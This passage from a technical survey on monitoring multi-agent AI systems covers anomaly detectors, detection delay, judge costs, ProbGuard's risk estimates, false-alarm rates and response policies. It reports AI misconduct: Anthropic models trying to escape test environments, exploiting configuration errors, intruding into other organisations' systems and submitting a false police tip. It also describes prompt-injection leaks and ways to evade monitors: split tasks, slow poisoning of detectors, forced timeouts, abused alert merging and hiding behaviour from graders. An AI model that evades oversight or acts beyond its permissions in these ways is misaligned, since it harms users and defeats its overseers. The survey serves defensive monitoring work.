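The remaining evidence is a correlation across eight models, mostly from tests with simulated banking tasks. The correlation may partly reflect the origin of the rules, since rules derived from attacks on GPT-4o mini would work better on models that carry out attacks in a similar way. It makes sense to test a rule set on the model in use, and again after changing models.

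### Looking for unusual behaviour

Neither broad nor narrow rules help with a risk that nobody has thought of. Anomaly detection offers a way around this, because the developer describes or learns what is normal rather than what is unsafe, and the monitor reports departures from normal behaviour.

SentinelAgent (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a run as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. Before the run, the system uses the agents' roles and tools to build a graph of all permitted connections. During the run, it records the connections the agents actually use.

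The system has three parts. An event monitor collects traces through OpenTelemetry and converts them into nodes and edges. A behaviour analyser uses fixed rules and language models to check whether each agent keeps to its role and whether any message contains an injected instruction. It also compares the sequence of steps with a library of attack paths. If a path looks suspicious, the analyser rechecks its nodes and edges with a stricter threshold, and if it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person. Finally, a risk responder sends an alert with the probable origin of the problem and the route it took.

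He and colleagues tried SentinelAgent on two systems. In an email assistant with three agents, it detected an email that tricked the assistant into forwarding a malicious link, and another that got it to reveal the user's calendar. In Magentic-One, it traced an attack in which a text file led the agents to run a program that uploaded private data. They report no recall or false positive rate, so these cases show how the design works but not how often it would succeed.

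As with OpenTelemetry's trees, the shape of the graph is often not enough to reveal an attack, so SentinelAgent also has to examine message content. For example, the two attacks on the email assistant followed paths that also occur in normal use.

SentinelAgent considers treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a potential attack, but rejects this because it would cause many false positives. Instead, a language model proposes abnormal behaviours based on what each agent can do, and security experts revise the list. This makes the alerts more useful, but the list again contains only attacks that a person or a model has thought of. Analysts are supposed to review the logs regularly and add any new attacks they find.

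GUARDIAN, by Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), goes further in learning what is normal from the data. It monitors agents that answer the same question over several rounds and read each other's answers. Each answer becomes a node with an embedding of its text, and an edge connects it to every answer in the next round that drew on it. A neural network compresses this graph into a smaller representation and then tries to reconstruct the original. It learns by reducing the error

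L = α · L_text + (1 − α) · L_links,

where L_text is the error in the reconstructed embeddings, L_links the error in the reconstructed connections, and α the weight of the text. GUARDIAN also limits how much information the compressed version can retain. The network reconstructs common patterns well and unusual ones badly, so an answer with a large error is suspicious. GUARDIAN removes the most suspicious agent after each round and continues training on the answers that remain. Nobody has to label any answers as right or wrong.

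The tests used 100 questions from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, fact-checking and biographies, usually with four agents. Errors arose when an agent hallucinated, when the researchers instructed an agent to mislead the others, or when the researchers altered messages between agents. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, GUARDIAN's detection rate was between 66.9% and 94.7%, on a measure that gives more weight to early rounds. Between 8.3% and 30.7% of the agents it removed had done nothing wrong.

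GUARDIAN also improved the final answers, though its lead over the best alternative was much smaller with a stronger model. When agents hallucinated on the mathematics questions, accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo was 34.6% in an unprotected debate, 40.8% with the best alternative and 56.2% with GUARDIAN. With GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 52.3%, 76.4% and 78.5%. On the mathematics questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 55.1% with three agents to 45.5% with seven, although Zhou and colleagues describe its performance as consistent for teams of different sizes.

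These results would not carry over easily to the shop. In a debate, the agents all do the same job, so an agent that disagrees with the rest is probably wrong. If GUARDIAN removes an agent by mistake, the others can continue. The shop has only one agent that can query the database, and its messages are supposed to differ from those of the email agent. Removing the database agent by mistake would stop the service. Zhou and colleagues did not test agents that use tools to change anything outside the conversation.

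Another difficulty for both systems is that most unusual behaviour is harmless. If the shop starts selling gift cards, its agents will exchange new kinds of messages. A Christmas sale could multiply refunds, and a new model could change the wording of every message overnight. An anomaly detector might flag all of this until it had seen enough examples. Fast retraining would shorten the period of false alarms, but it would also help a patient attacker. If the detector misses the first few improper queries, it will then learn from them as examples of normal behaviour.

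Split tasks also remain difficult, because the attacker chooses parts that look ordinary. The bound Hu and Wang prove applies to both learned detectors and written rules. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful for harm that is both new and visibly different, such as the agent that creates thousands of empty files. Once a person confirms such a case, the developers can write a predicate for it.

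### When monitors and agents share a model

The shop may run its agents and judges on the same language model because this is cheaper and easier to maintain. Text that misleads an agent may then mislead the judge too. Suppose that 1,000 delivery notes contain planted instructions and the database agent follows them in 100 cases. In a general test, the judge misses 10% of violations. If its errors are independent of the agent's, it will miss about ten of the 100. But the judge runs on the same model that these 100 notes misled. If it misses 60 of them for the same reason, its recall on the violations that actually occur is 40%, compared with 90% in the general test.

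Anderson worries that many agents could also go wrong at the same time. A harmful idea may spread from agent to agent, as in the attack on Hugging Face, where some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part. Or something in a shared environment, such as a file in a company's code repository, may push every agent that reads it towards the same bad behaviour. A monitor has to read the same messages and files, so it could be susceptible too. It is unclear whether monitors can be influenced this way in practice.

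Anderson concludes that monitors should always use a different model from the agents, preferably one from another developer. Monitors usually run on a different model already, but less often on one from another developer. Anderson bases this recommendation on an argument about how failures could spread, not on a measurement of how many more violations such a monitor would catch. Rao and Callison-Burch find that different kinds of judges make many of the same confident errors, which suggests that the benefit may be limited.

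Using a judge from a second model family also has drawbacks. The shop would have to send its customers' data to another company or run a model itself, and the other model might be a worse judge. The shop could compare the judges by collecting notes that had fooled its own agents and measuring how many of the resulting violations each judge recognised. Where ordinary code can do the check, using it avoids the weaknesses of language models.

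Training can create new blind spots. According to Anderson, adding another language model to grade agents during training does not solve the problem if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, because the agents may learn to hide it from the grader. Tight token and turn limits during training could also make agents' messages to each other shorter and harder to interpret. The instrumentation would still record every message, but a judge might no longer understand what the agents had agreed to do.

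## How soon can an alert arrive, and what does the checking cost?

A monitor that recognises a violation may still raise its alert too late to prevent the harm. The detection delay D, the time between a violation and its alert, has five parts:

D = capture + queueing + window + judging + delivery.

Capture is the time until the event reaches the stream, and queueing is the time until a judge is free to read it. Some monitors must then collect a window of events before they can decide. Judging is the judge's running time, and delivery is the time until the alert reaches a person or program that can act on it.

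Suppose events in the shop are two seconds apart. In the address-list attack, the database agent queries all addresses at e₄ and the email agent sends the list at e₈, eight seconds later. With invented times for each part, the alert about e₄ could take this long:

| Part of the delay | Monitor that is always on | Monitor that has to be switched on first |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 1 s | 1 s |
| Queueing | 3 s | 3 s |
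| Window | 0 s | 20 s |
| Judging | 2 s | 2 s |
| Delivery | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 6.5 s | 26.5 s |

The first monitor raises its alert 1.5 seconds before the email goes out. A program could pause the email agent in that time, but a person could not.

The 20 seconds in the second column are the worst case for TrinityGuard's progressive mode with a ten-event window. If the violation is the first event in the window, nine more events must arrive before the global monitor decides. That takes 18 seconds, and the decision takes another two. If the specialist starts with the event after that decision, it never judges the violation. A violation equally likely to fall anywhere in the window waits 4.5 events on average. At night, when the shop has few customers, a window could take hours to fill, so it should also close after a fixed time.

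Queueing depends on how busy the judge is. If events arrive at random and judging times vary widely around an average of s seconds, the average wait is roughly

s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the judge is busy. With s = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the wait is three seconds, as in the table. If a Christmas sale increases traffic by half, ρ rises to 0.9 and the wait to 18 seconds, so the alert comes well after the email. A developer who measures delay on a quiet day will therefore underestimate it for busy days.

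### A delay of 81 days

The longest delays can come from records that nobody checks. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The 81-day delay includes both detecting the tip and reporting it.

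The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

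The case involved a single model rather than a monitored team of agents, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a group of monitors would work. But it does show that a judge's speed may matter little. An inline check on form submissions could have stopped the tip, and even an alert within an hour would have let Anthropic ask the police to delete it the same day.

One of the four intrusions into other organisations' systems took even longer to discover. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

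### What an alert can still prevent

An asynchronous monitor can prevent harm only if D is shorter than the time between the violation and the harm. That time varies greatly between a database read, an email and a payment:

| Unsafe action | Inline check | Alert after 6.5 seconds | Alert the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database agent reads all addresses | Prevents the read | The agent has the list, but the shop may still stop it from leaving | The shop can remove the planted note and warn customers |
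| The email agent sends the list to a stranger | Prevents the email | The list is gone, but the shop can stop further emails | The shop can warn customers |
| An agent refunds the wrong person | Prevents the refund | The shop can cancel the refund if the payment provider has not processed it | The shop has to ask for the money back |

The shop can therefore reasonably monitor internal reads asynchronously, as long as something checks the email inline. It could also hold every outgoing email for 30 seconds to give its asynchronous monitor more time. The email agent could keep working meanwhile, and an alert after 6.5 seconds would still arrive before the email left. Customers would hardly notice the delay, but any later step that depended on the email would have to wait.

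Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes using both approaches in its own testing. When a model aggressively tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors read the transcripts of recent evaluations. They found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's sandbox software, which isolates a test from outside systems, but found configuration errors that models had made use of. The models had already acted by then, so Anthropic could only correct the settings for later tests.

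### Waiting for the slowest monitor

When several inline monitors check an event one after another, their checking times add up. Running them in parallel is much faster on average, because the event is held only until the slowest monitor finishes. But with many monitors, events are often delayed even if each monitor is only occasionally slow.

Suppose each of 20 monitors takes longer than two seconds on 5% of events, independently of the others. All 20 finish within two seconds on 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of events, so waiting for all of them takes longer than that on about 64%. With three monitors, the share is 14%. To keep the share at 5% with 20 monitors, each one could exceed two seconds on no more than about 0.26% of events.

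The monitors are unlikely to be fully independent. If they all call the same language model, a busy server slows them together, so their delays fall on the same events. If all 20 were always slow at the same time, only 5% of events would wait longer than two seconds. Sharing a model therefore delays fewer events, but it also lets one outage stop every monitor.

### The number of judge calls

If every monitor judges every event, a run with 200 events and 20 monitors needs 200 × 20 = 4,000 judge calls. Their cost depends even more on how much each judge reads. At 200 tokens per event, judges that read only the current event process

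20 × 200 × 200 = 0.8 million tokens,

not counting their instructions. Judges that reread the whole run each time process

20 × 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 80.4 million tokens.

At an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, monitoring the run costs $0.16 in the first case and about $16 in the second. A monitor that keeps a short state, such as how many more events the email ban applies to, avoids most of this rereading.

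### Cheap checks first

Another way to save money is to let a cheap check read everything and pass only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one c₂, and a share p of cases moves on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + p × c₂.

In the $16 example, each call costs about 0.4 cents. Suppose a small model could make the first check for 0.01 cents and send 5% of cases for a second check at the original price. The 4,000 first checks would cost 40 cents and the 200 second checks 80 cents, for a total of $1.20. If the first check took 0.3 seconds and the second took 3 seconds, the average delay would be 0.3 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.45 seconds, though cases that needed both checks would take 3.3 seconds.

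Filtering with the cheap check first lowers recall, because the expensive judge never receives the violations that the check misses. If the first stage flags 95% of violations and the second recognises 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86%, so it makes sense to tune the first stage to flag too much.

In its large search for further intrusions, Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs such as web and IP addresses, which left 1.9% of them for Claude to review. This filter suits the search because an intrusion over the internet usually leaves an address in the transcript. Goal drift has no comparable marker, so a cheap filter for it would have to be another language model.

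### Checking only consequential calls inline

Most events in a run change nothing outside it. Suppose 10 of the 200 events are outgoing emails, refunds or database changes, and the shop has three inline monitors for them. It could check the other 190 events asynchronously.

| Inline checks | Judge calls that hold up an event | Events that wait longer than two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 monitors on all 200 events | 4,000 | about 128 |
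| 3 monitors on 10 events | 30 | about 1.4 |

This relies on the developers to judge which calls have consequences. OpenAI's agents built their message board in a service for downloading software packages, and a developer could easily have classed a download request as harmless. The asynchronous monitors should still read calls classed as harmless, and the developers should update the list when they find another type of call that can cause harm.

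### When a judge does not answer in time

An inline monitor needs a time limit, because otherwise one unanswered request to the judge could hold up a customer's order indefinitely. The developer also has to choose what happens when the limit expires. During an outage, blocking the action stops the shop's work, while allowing it leaves the shop unprotected. If the system allows actions after a timeout, an attacker might also cause one by planting a very long text for the judge to read.

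The time limit can affect which actions go ahead more than the judges do. With the 20 monitors above and a two-second limit, 64% of events would be missing at least one verdict. Blocking an action after any timeout would then stop most of the shop's work, while allowing it would often mean acting on an incomplete check.

The better choice depends on what is at stake. Let q be the probability that the action is unsafe, L the loss if an unsafe action goes ahead, and B the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected cost if

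q × L > (1 − q) × B.

Suppose one email in 1,000 is unsafe and a wrongly blocked email costs the shop €5 in staff time. If an email has an attachment from the customer database, a leak might cost €50,000. The expected loss is €50 from allowing that email and about €5 from blocking it, so blocking is better. If an email only confirms the opening hours, an error might cost €20. The expected loss from allowing that email is two cents, so the shop should allow it.

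The shop could also have ordinary code decide after a timeout. For example, the code could send the email if it has no attachment and is addressed to the customer who asked the question, and otherwise hold it for a person. Whatever the rule, the judge should still finish its check if the deadline passes, because a late verdict can still produce an alert.

### Published overheads

The measured overhead of existing monitors varies widely. Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec evaluates the conditions of an explicit rule in one to three milliseconds. QuadSentinel's guards increased the agents' running time on AgentHarm by a third, and GuardAgent, which writes and runs a program for each check, more than doubled it.

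For a rough comparison, suppose a one-minute task includes 20 tool calls. If AgentSpec checked 25 rules one after another at three milliseconds each, it would add 20 × 25 × 0.003 = 1.5 seconds. At the ratios measured on AgentHarm, QuadSentinel would add about 20 seconds and GuardAgent about 74. However, the three systems do different work. AgentSpec is fast when code can evaluate a condition, but a condition that needs a language model, such as whether an email contains personal data, would take as long as the model takes to respond.

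Many systems have no overhead figures. In August 2026, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* compared six enforcement systems and found that only AgentSpec had quantified its overhead. None of the studies in the survey reported how enforcement affected the duration of a whole task. The survey lists ProbGuard, a monitor that predicts violations, among the five systems without figures, but ProbGuard's paper does contain timings, so the correct number is probably four.

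The survey also proposes a rule for choosing between monitors. A developer sets a maximum delay and a minimum share of safety requirements that the monitor must be able to express. Among the monitors that meet both limits, the developer picks the one under which agents complete the most tasks safely and correctly. No study in the survey reports all three quantities consistently enough to apply the rule, so the shop would have to measure them itself.

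### Estimating the risk of a future violation

A monitor could also warn before anything unsafe happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A check of the rule itself would raise an alert only after the ten minutes had passed. ProbGuard could warn as the robot sets off to fetch a package from the porch, if earlier runs show that such errands often take too long.

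Before deployment, developers choose a set of predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard then counts in recorded runs how often each state followed each other state, and builds a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability of a move from state i to state j is

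P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ the number of different moves from i that the developers consider possible. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it is missing from the recordings.

A chain for the shop could have three states:

- **H**: an agent holds several customers' records.
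- **F**: the request is finished and the agents no longer hold the records.
- **U**: the records have left the shop, which is unsafe.

Suppose the recordings contain 97 moves from H. The run stayed in H after 59 of them, finished after 29 and led to a leak after 9. Three moves are possible, so the estimates are 60/100, 30/100 and 10/100. F and U are final. If x is the probability of staying safe from H, then

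x = 0.6x + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0,

which gives x = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

ProbGuard intervenes when x falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it intervenes as soon as an agent holds the records, but with θ = 0.7 it does not intervene. A run stays in H for 1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5 moves on average, so at two seconds per move, the warning comes about five seconds before the records leak or the request ends harmlessly.

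Such a chain can't distinguish between runs that are in the same state. In the example, the value is 0.75 whether an agent fetched the records for a monthly delivery report or because of a planted note, since both runs are in state H. The developers could add a predicate to separate these cases, but it would need a judge and could double the number of states.

Rare violations are also hard to estimate. If 60 of the 97 moves stayed in H, 37 finished and none leaked, the estimates would be 61%, 38% and 1%. The probability of staying safe would be 38/39, or about 97.4%. The remaining 2.6% risk would come entirely from the 1 added to the leak count, not from evidence. The shop could include recordings of attack tests, but leaks are much more common in those than in ordinary work, so the chain would overestimate the risk.

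### Warning times in simulated driving

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard in a simulator with Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code and contains no language model. The rules included deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. For these, ProbGuard combines the Markov chain with a countdown, much like the automaton for the shop's email ban. It learned each chain from 30 recorded runs of a scenario. The table gives the average warning time in seconds:

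| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Not stopping at a red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Not stopping at a red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Not stopping at a red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
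| Not stopping for a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False positive rate on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold at which ProbGuard also flagged every safe run, so an alarm at the start of every trip would do at least as well. The useful results are those for θ = 0.3, where ProbGuard warned before every violation and raised no false alarms, although the safe runs covered only six kinds of scenario.

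Even at θ = 0.3, some warnings would be useless in practice. The warning times come from the simulator's clock, which doesn't count the roughly 0.1 seconds a check takes to compute, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead would arrive after the violation. To limit the overhead, the researchers suggest running the monitor once every half second to one second. The wait between checks could also make the warnings of 0.34 and 0.77 seconds too late, leaving four useful warnings out of seven.

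ProbGuard warned about the yellow light more than five seconds before the ten-second countdown could have started. It could predict the violation that early because it had learned from runs of the same scenario, in which the car tended to make the same mistake. On an unfamiliar road, its warning would probably come later.

The researchers also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than the most sensitive version of REDriver in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. Without REDriver's false positive rate, we can't tell which monitor is better overall.

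### Fewer accidents, fewer finished tasks

The second test used an agent based on GPT-4o mini that carried out household tasks in a simulator. ProbGuard either stopped the agent when the estimated safety fell below θ or added a warning to its prompt. The warning included the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction, and the agent could then revise its plan.

| Response to a predicted violation | Tasks with unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
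|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten, so the main drawback of monitoring here is the lost work. Warning the agent was a much better compromise, which reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% and preserved about 80% of the completed tasks. But a warning would be a poor defence for the shop's customer list, because an agent that has followed a planted note may also ignore a warning.

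Calculating a probability took about 430 milliseconds, but Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate the value for every state in advance, so the monitor only has to look it up. The lookup took 5–8 milliseconds for the smallest chains, 28 milliseconds for 16 states and less than 50 for 32. Runs with ProbGuard also used 12% fewer tokens on average than runs with AgentSpec, because ProbGuard ended some dangerous runs before the agent made further calls to its model. These timings apply when code can read the state directly. If the shop needed a judge to recognise customer records in a message, the judge would take most of the time.

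### From one agent to several

ProbGuard's paper includes a mathematical guarantee that the estimated probability is close to the true one, but the experiments used too few recorded runs for it to apply. To be within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, the driving tests would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs, and the household tests between 530 and about 100,000. Thirty runs were still enough for useful warnings in these tests. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states capture everything relevant about the past.

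*Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the result on warning times its lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study in two narrow settings. The survey still suggests using such predictions as early warnings, while reserving hard blocks for severe violations that are nearly certain.

The survey also notes that neither ProbGuard nor AgentSpec's rule monitor has been evaluated with more than one agent. The number of states is likely to be a serious obstacle for ProbGuard. Five predicates about one agent give up to 2⁵ = 32 states, the largest number in the timing tests. Five predicates about each of the shop's three agents give up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Many of these states would be impossible or never occur, but 30 recorded runs would still cover only a small part of the rest, and the shop would have no evidence about what usually follows the states those runs missed.

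## How many alerts will be false, and what should follow an alert?

Most alerts from a live monitor may be false even if the monitor did well in tests. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are unsafe, which is usually much lower in real use than on a benchmark. Let b be the base rate, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. The monitor correctly flags a share r × b of all cases and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b), so

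precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

In the AgentHarm test of *QuadSentinel*, recall was 85.2% and the false positive rate was 2.3%. If both rates stayed the same in live use, precision would still change with the base rate:

| Share of cases that are unsafe | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as on the benchmark | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

Suppose the shop handles 100,000 runs a month, of which 100 are unsafe:

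| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 2,298 | 97,602 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,383 | 97,617 | 100,000 |

At a base rate of one in 1,000, only about one alert in 28 is correct. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 3.6% to 4.2%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor is that good, a test would need about 3,500 safe cases without a single false alarm. The AgentHarm test had at most 176 safe cases. Given the wider confidence interval for the monitor's false positive rate (0.3% to 8.0%), precision could be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

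Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Only one record in 50,000 then belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than about one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% would be genuine. The traffic figures are assumed, but whenever attacks are rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector very rarely flags harmless records. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such alarms, and noted that the best time to get around a burglar alarm is the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

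### False alarms from 20 monitors

Each additional monitor adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each of 20 monitors wrongly flags 1% of safe events, independently of the others. The chance that none of them flags a given safe event is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%, so together they flag about 18% of safe events. A safe run of 50 events involves 20 × 50 = 1,000 verdicts, so it would produce ten false alarms on average, and the chance of it producing none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

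For only 1% of safe 50-event runs to be flagged, each monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one event in 100,000, which happens to be Axelsson's figure. The shop can also have its monitors judge fewer events. If three monitors each check only ten consequential events, a run needs 30 verdicts, and about 26% of safe runs would contain a false alarm.

Even one good monitor interrupts many long runs. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in Anthropic's internal test. At that rate, 18% of sessions with 50 checked calls would have at least one false block if the errors were independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of live sessions at Gusto, a software company, have included at least one block since mid-May. That figure includes correct blocks, and Anthropic doesn't report how many there were.

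Twenty monitors are unlikely to make independent errors, especially if they all run on the same model. Together they would flag 1% of safe events if they always made the same mistakes, and 20% if no two of them ever raised a false alarm on the same event. Ray gives bounds of this kind for any gate that blocks when at least one judge objects.

*SynthAVE* (2026) provides one measurement between these extremes. It used 21 configurations of language-model judges to check labels for online shopping data, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.36 (0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families). With a correlation of 0.36, the 20 monitors would flag about 5% of safe events instead of 18%, under a standard model of correlated errors called the beta-binomial distribution. About 92% of safe 50-event runs would still contain a false alarm if errors on different events were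 independent. The judges in *SynthAVE* all answered the same question, whereas TrinityGuard's monitors look for different risks, so the monitors' errors may be less correlated.

### What it costs to reduce false alarms

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more violations. Suppose a judge has QuadSentinel's recall and false positive rate, and its suspicion scores for safe and unsafe runs follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that reduces the false positive rate to 0.1% would also reduce recall from 85% to 48%. In the shop's 100,000 runs, the number of alerts would fall from 2,383 to about 148 and precision would rise to 32%, but the judge would miss 52 unsafe runs instead of 15.

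*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off across models, where monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (r = −0.54). Ray proves that, for any given miss rate, no combination of judges using the same information can get the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum. More information can lower this minimum only if it helps tell safe cases from unsafe ones. For example, giving the disclosure judge the recipient's customer record might prevent false alarms without lowering recall.

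A second judge that reviews the first one's objections can greatly improve precision. The table applies the error rates from two tests to a base rate of one in 1,000:

| System | Recall without and with second judge | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuadSentinel, on prepared tasks | 100% → 85.2% | 34.1% → 2.3% | 0.3% → 3.6% |
| Auto mode classifier, on real tool calls | 93.4% → 83% | 8.5% → 0.4% | 1.1% → 17% |

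In both systems, the second judge cost 10 to 15 percentage points of recall.

Requiring two judges to agree works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges both check emails for other customers' data, each with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 81% of leaks and 0.01% of safe emails. With a correlation φ between their errors, the share they both flag is

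p² + φ × p × (1 − p),

where p is the share that each one flags. At φ = 0.36, they would both flag 84% of leaks and 0.37% of safe emails. Agreement would then reduce false alarms by a factor of less than three, compared with 100 for independent judges.

Larger panels don't solve this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effective votes from k judges is

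k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Agreement among all monitors is therefore much weaker evidence of a violation than it would be if the monitors were independent.

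Specialist monitors shouldn't have to agree before an alert counts. If the shop ignored alerts raised by only one of its 20 monitors, the share of safe events flagged would fall from 18% to 1.7%, assuming independent errors. But it would also miss any violation that only one monitor looks for, such as goal drift.

Merging duplicate alerts saves reading time without discarding any violation, as long as each merged alert keeps all the evidence. It doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Merging can hide a violation if the merging rule is too broad. An attacker could trigger a trivial alert early in a run so that the later alert about the leak joins a group that someone has already dismissed. The shop can prevent this by reopening a group whenever a more serious alert arrives.

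### Matching the response to the harm

A false alarm costs very little if the shop only logs it, and much more if it stops an agent. The response should therefore depend on how serious the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it:

| Response | When it fits | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Minor harm that is easy to undo | An agent looks up the same order five times |
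| Ask the agent to revise | Minor harm that has not happened yet, from an agent that is probably not compromised | A draft quotes another customer's order number |
| Block the action | Serious harm that nobody can undo | An email contains the customer list |
| Pause the run | Possibly serious harm, where waiting is safe | An agent requests a second refund for the same order |
| Isolate an agent | Repeated violations by one agent | The database agent follows planted notes in several runs |
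| Call a person | High stakes and unclear evidence | A customer may or may not have agreed to share an address |

Blocking can be worthwhile even when precision is low. Using the same comparison of expected harm as for timeouts, blocking at a precision of 3.6% is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than 27 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. Sending an email with the customer list easily meets that threshold, but sending one about opening hours does not.

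Anthropic's auto mode treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. Agents can edit files inside a project without a classifier check because version control can restore the old versions. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send them has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

Whether the shop can undo an action may also depend on who receives the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that once data or a commitment has passed to another organisation, the sender cannot reverse it alone and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or the law. For example, the shop can delete an address list that the email agent sent to the wrong colleague, but if the list went to a courier company, the shop would have to ask the company to delete it.

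*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) turns these choices into a fixed policy for a single agent's plans. It blocks a plan with two or more critical violations. If there is only one, it blocks the plan when a learned risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user. It also asks the user about a high-severity violation, but returns the plan to the agent for revision if the violation is medium. If there are no violations, the user must approve the plan only when its risk score is at least 0.70.

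NEXUS chose the correct response in 64% of 128 synthetic cases, compared with 37% for its rules without the risk score. It was much better at separating safe plans from unsafe ones, with an F1 score of 0.949 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, but there are only 428 cases, so some cases must be in two sets and the results may be slightly too high.

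Warning an agent can be less effective than blocking an action. *ClawSentry* (2026) compares refusing to run a suspicious software package with allowing it and giving the agent a safety note. Refusal lowered the attack success rate by 2.06 percentage points more than the note did, and agents completed 1.10 percentage points more of their tasks with refusal. These differences are small, but some agent programs can't display a safety note at all, so developers should check that warnings reach the agent.

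When delay is harmless, a monitor can wait for more evidence. For example, the shop could hold a suspicious refund until the customer's next message. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### What a block does to the other agents

Blocking one agent can stall the agents that depend on it. If the monitor withholds the database agent's report at e₆, the coordinator may wait indefinitely, or repeat its request and trigger the same alert again. Isolating the database agent would stop every request that needs the database, including those from customers uninvolved in the attack.

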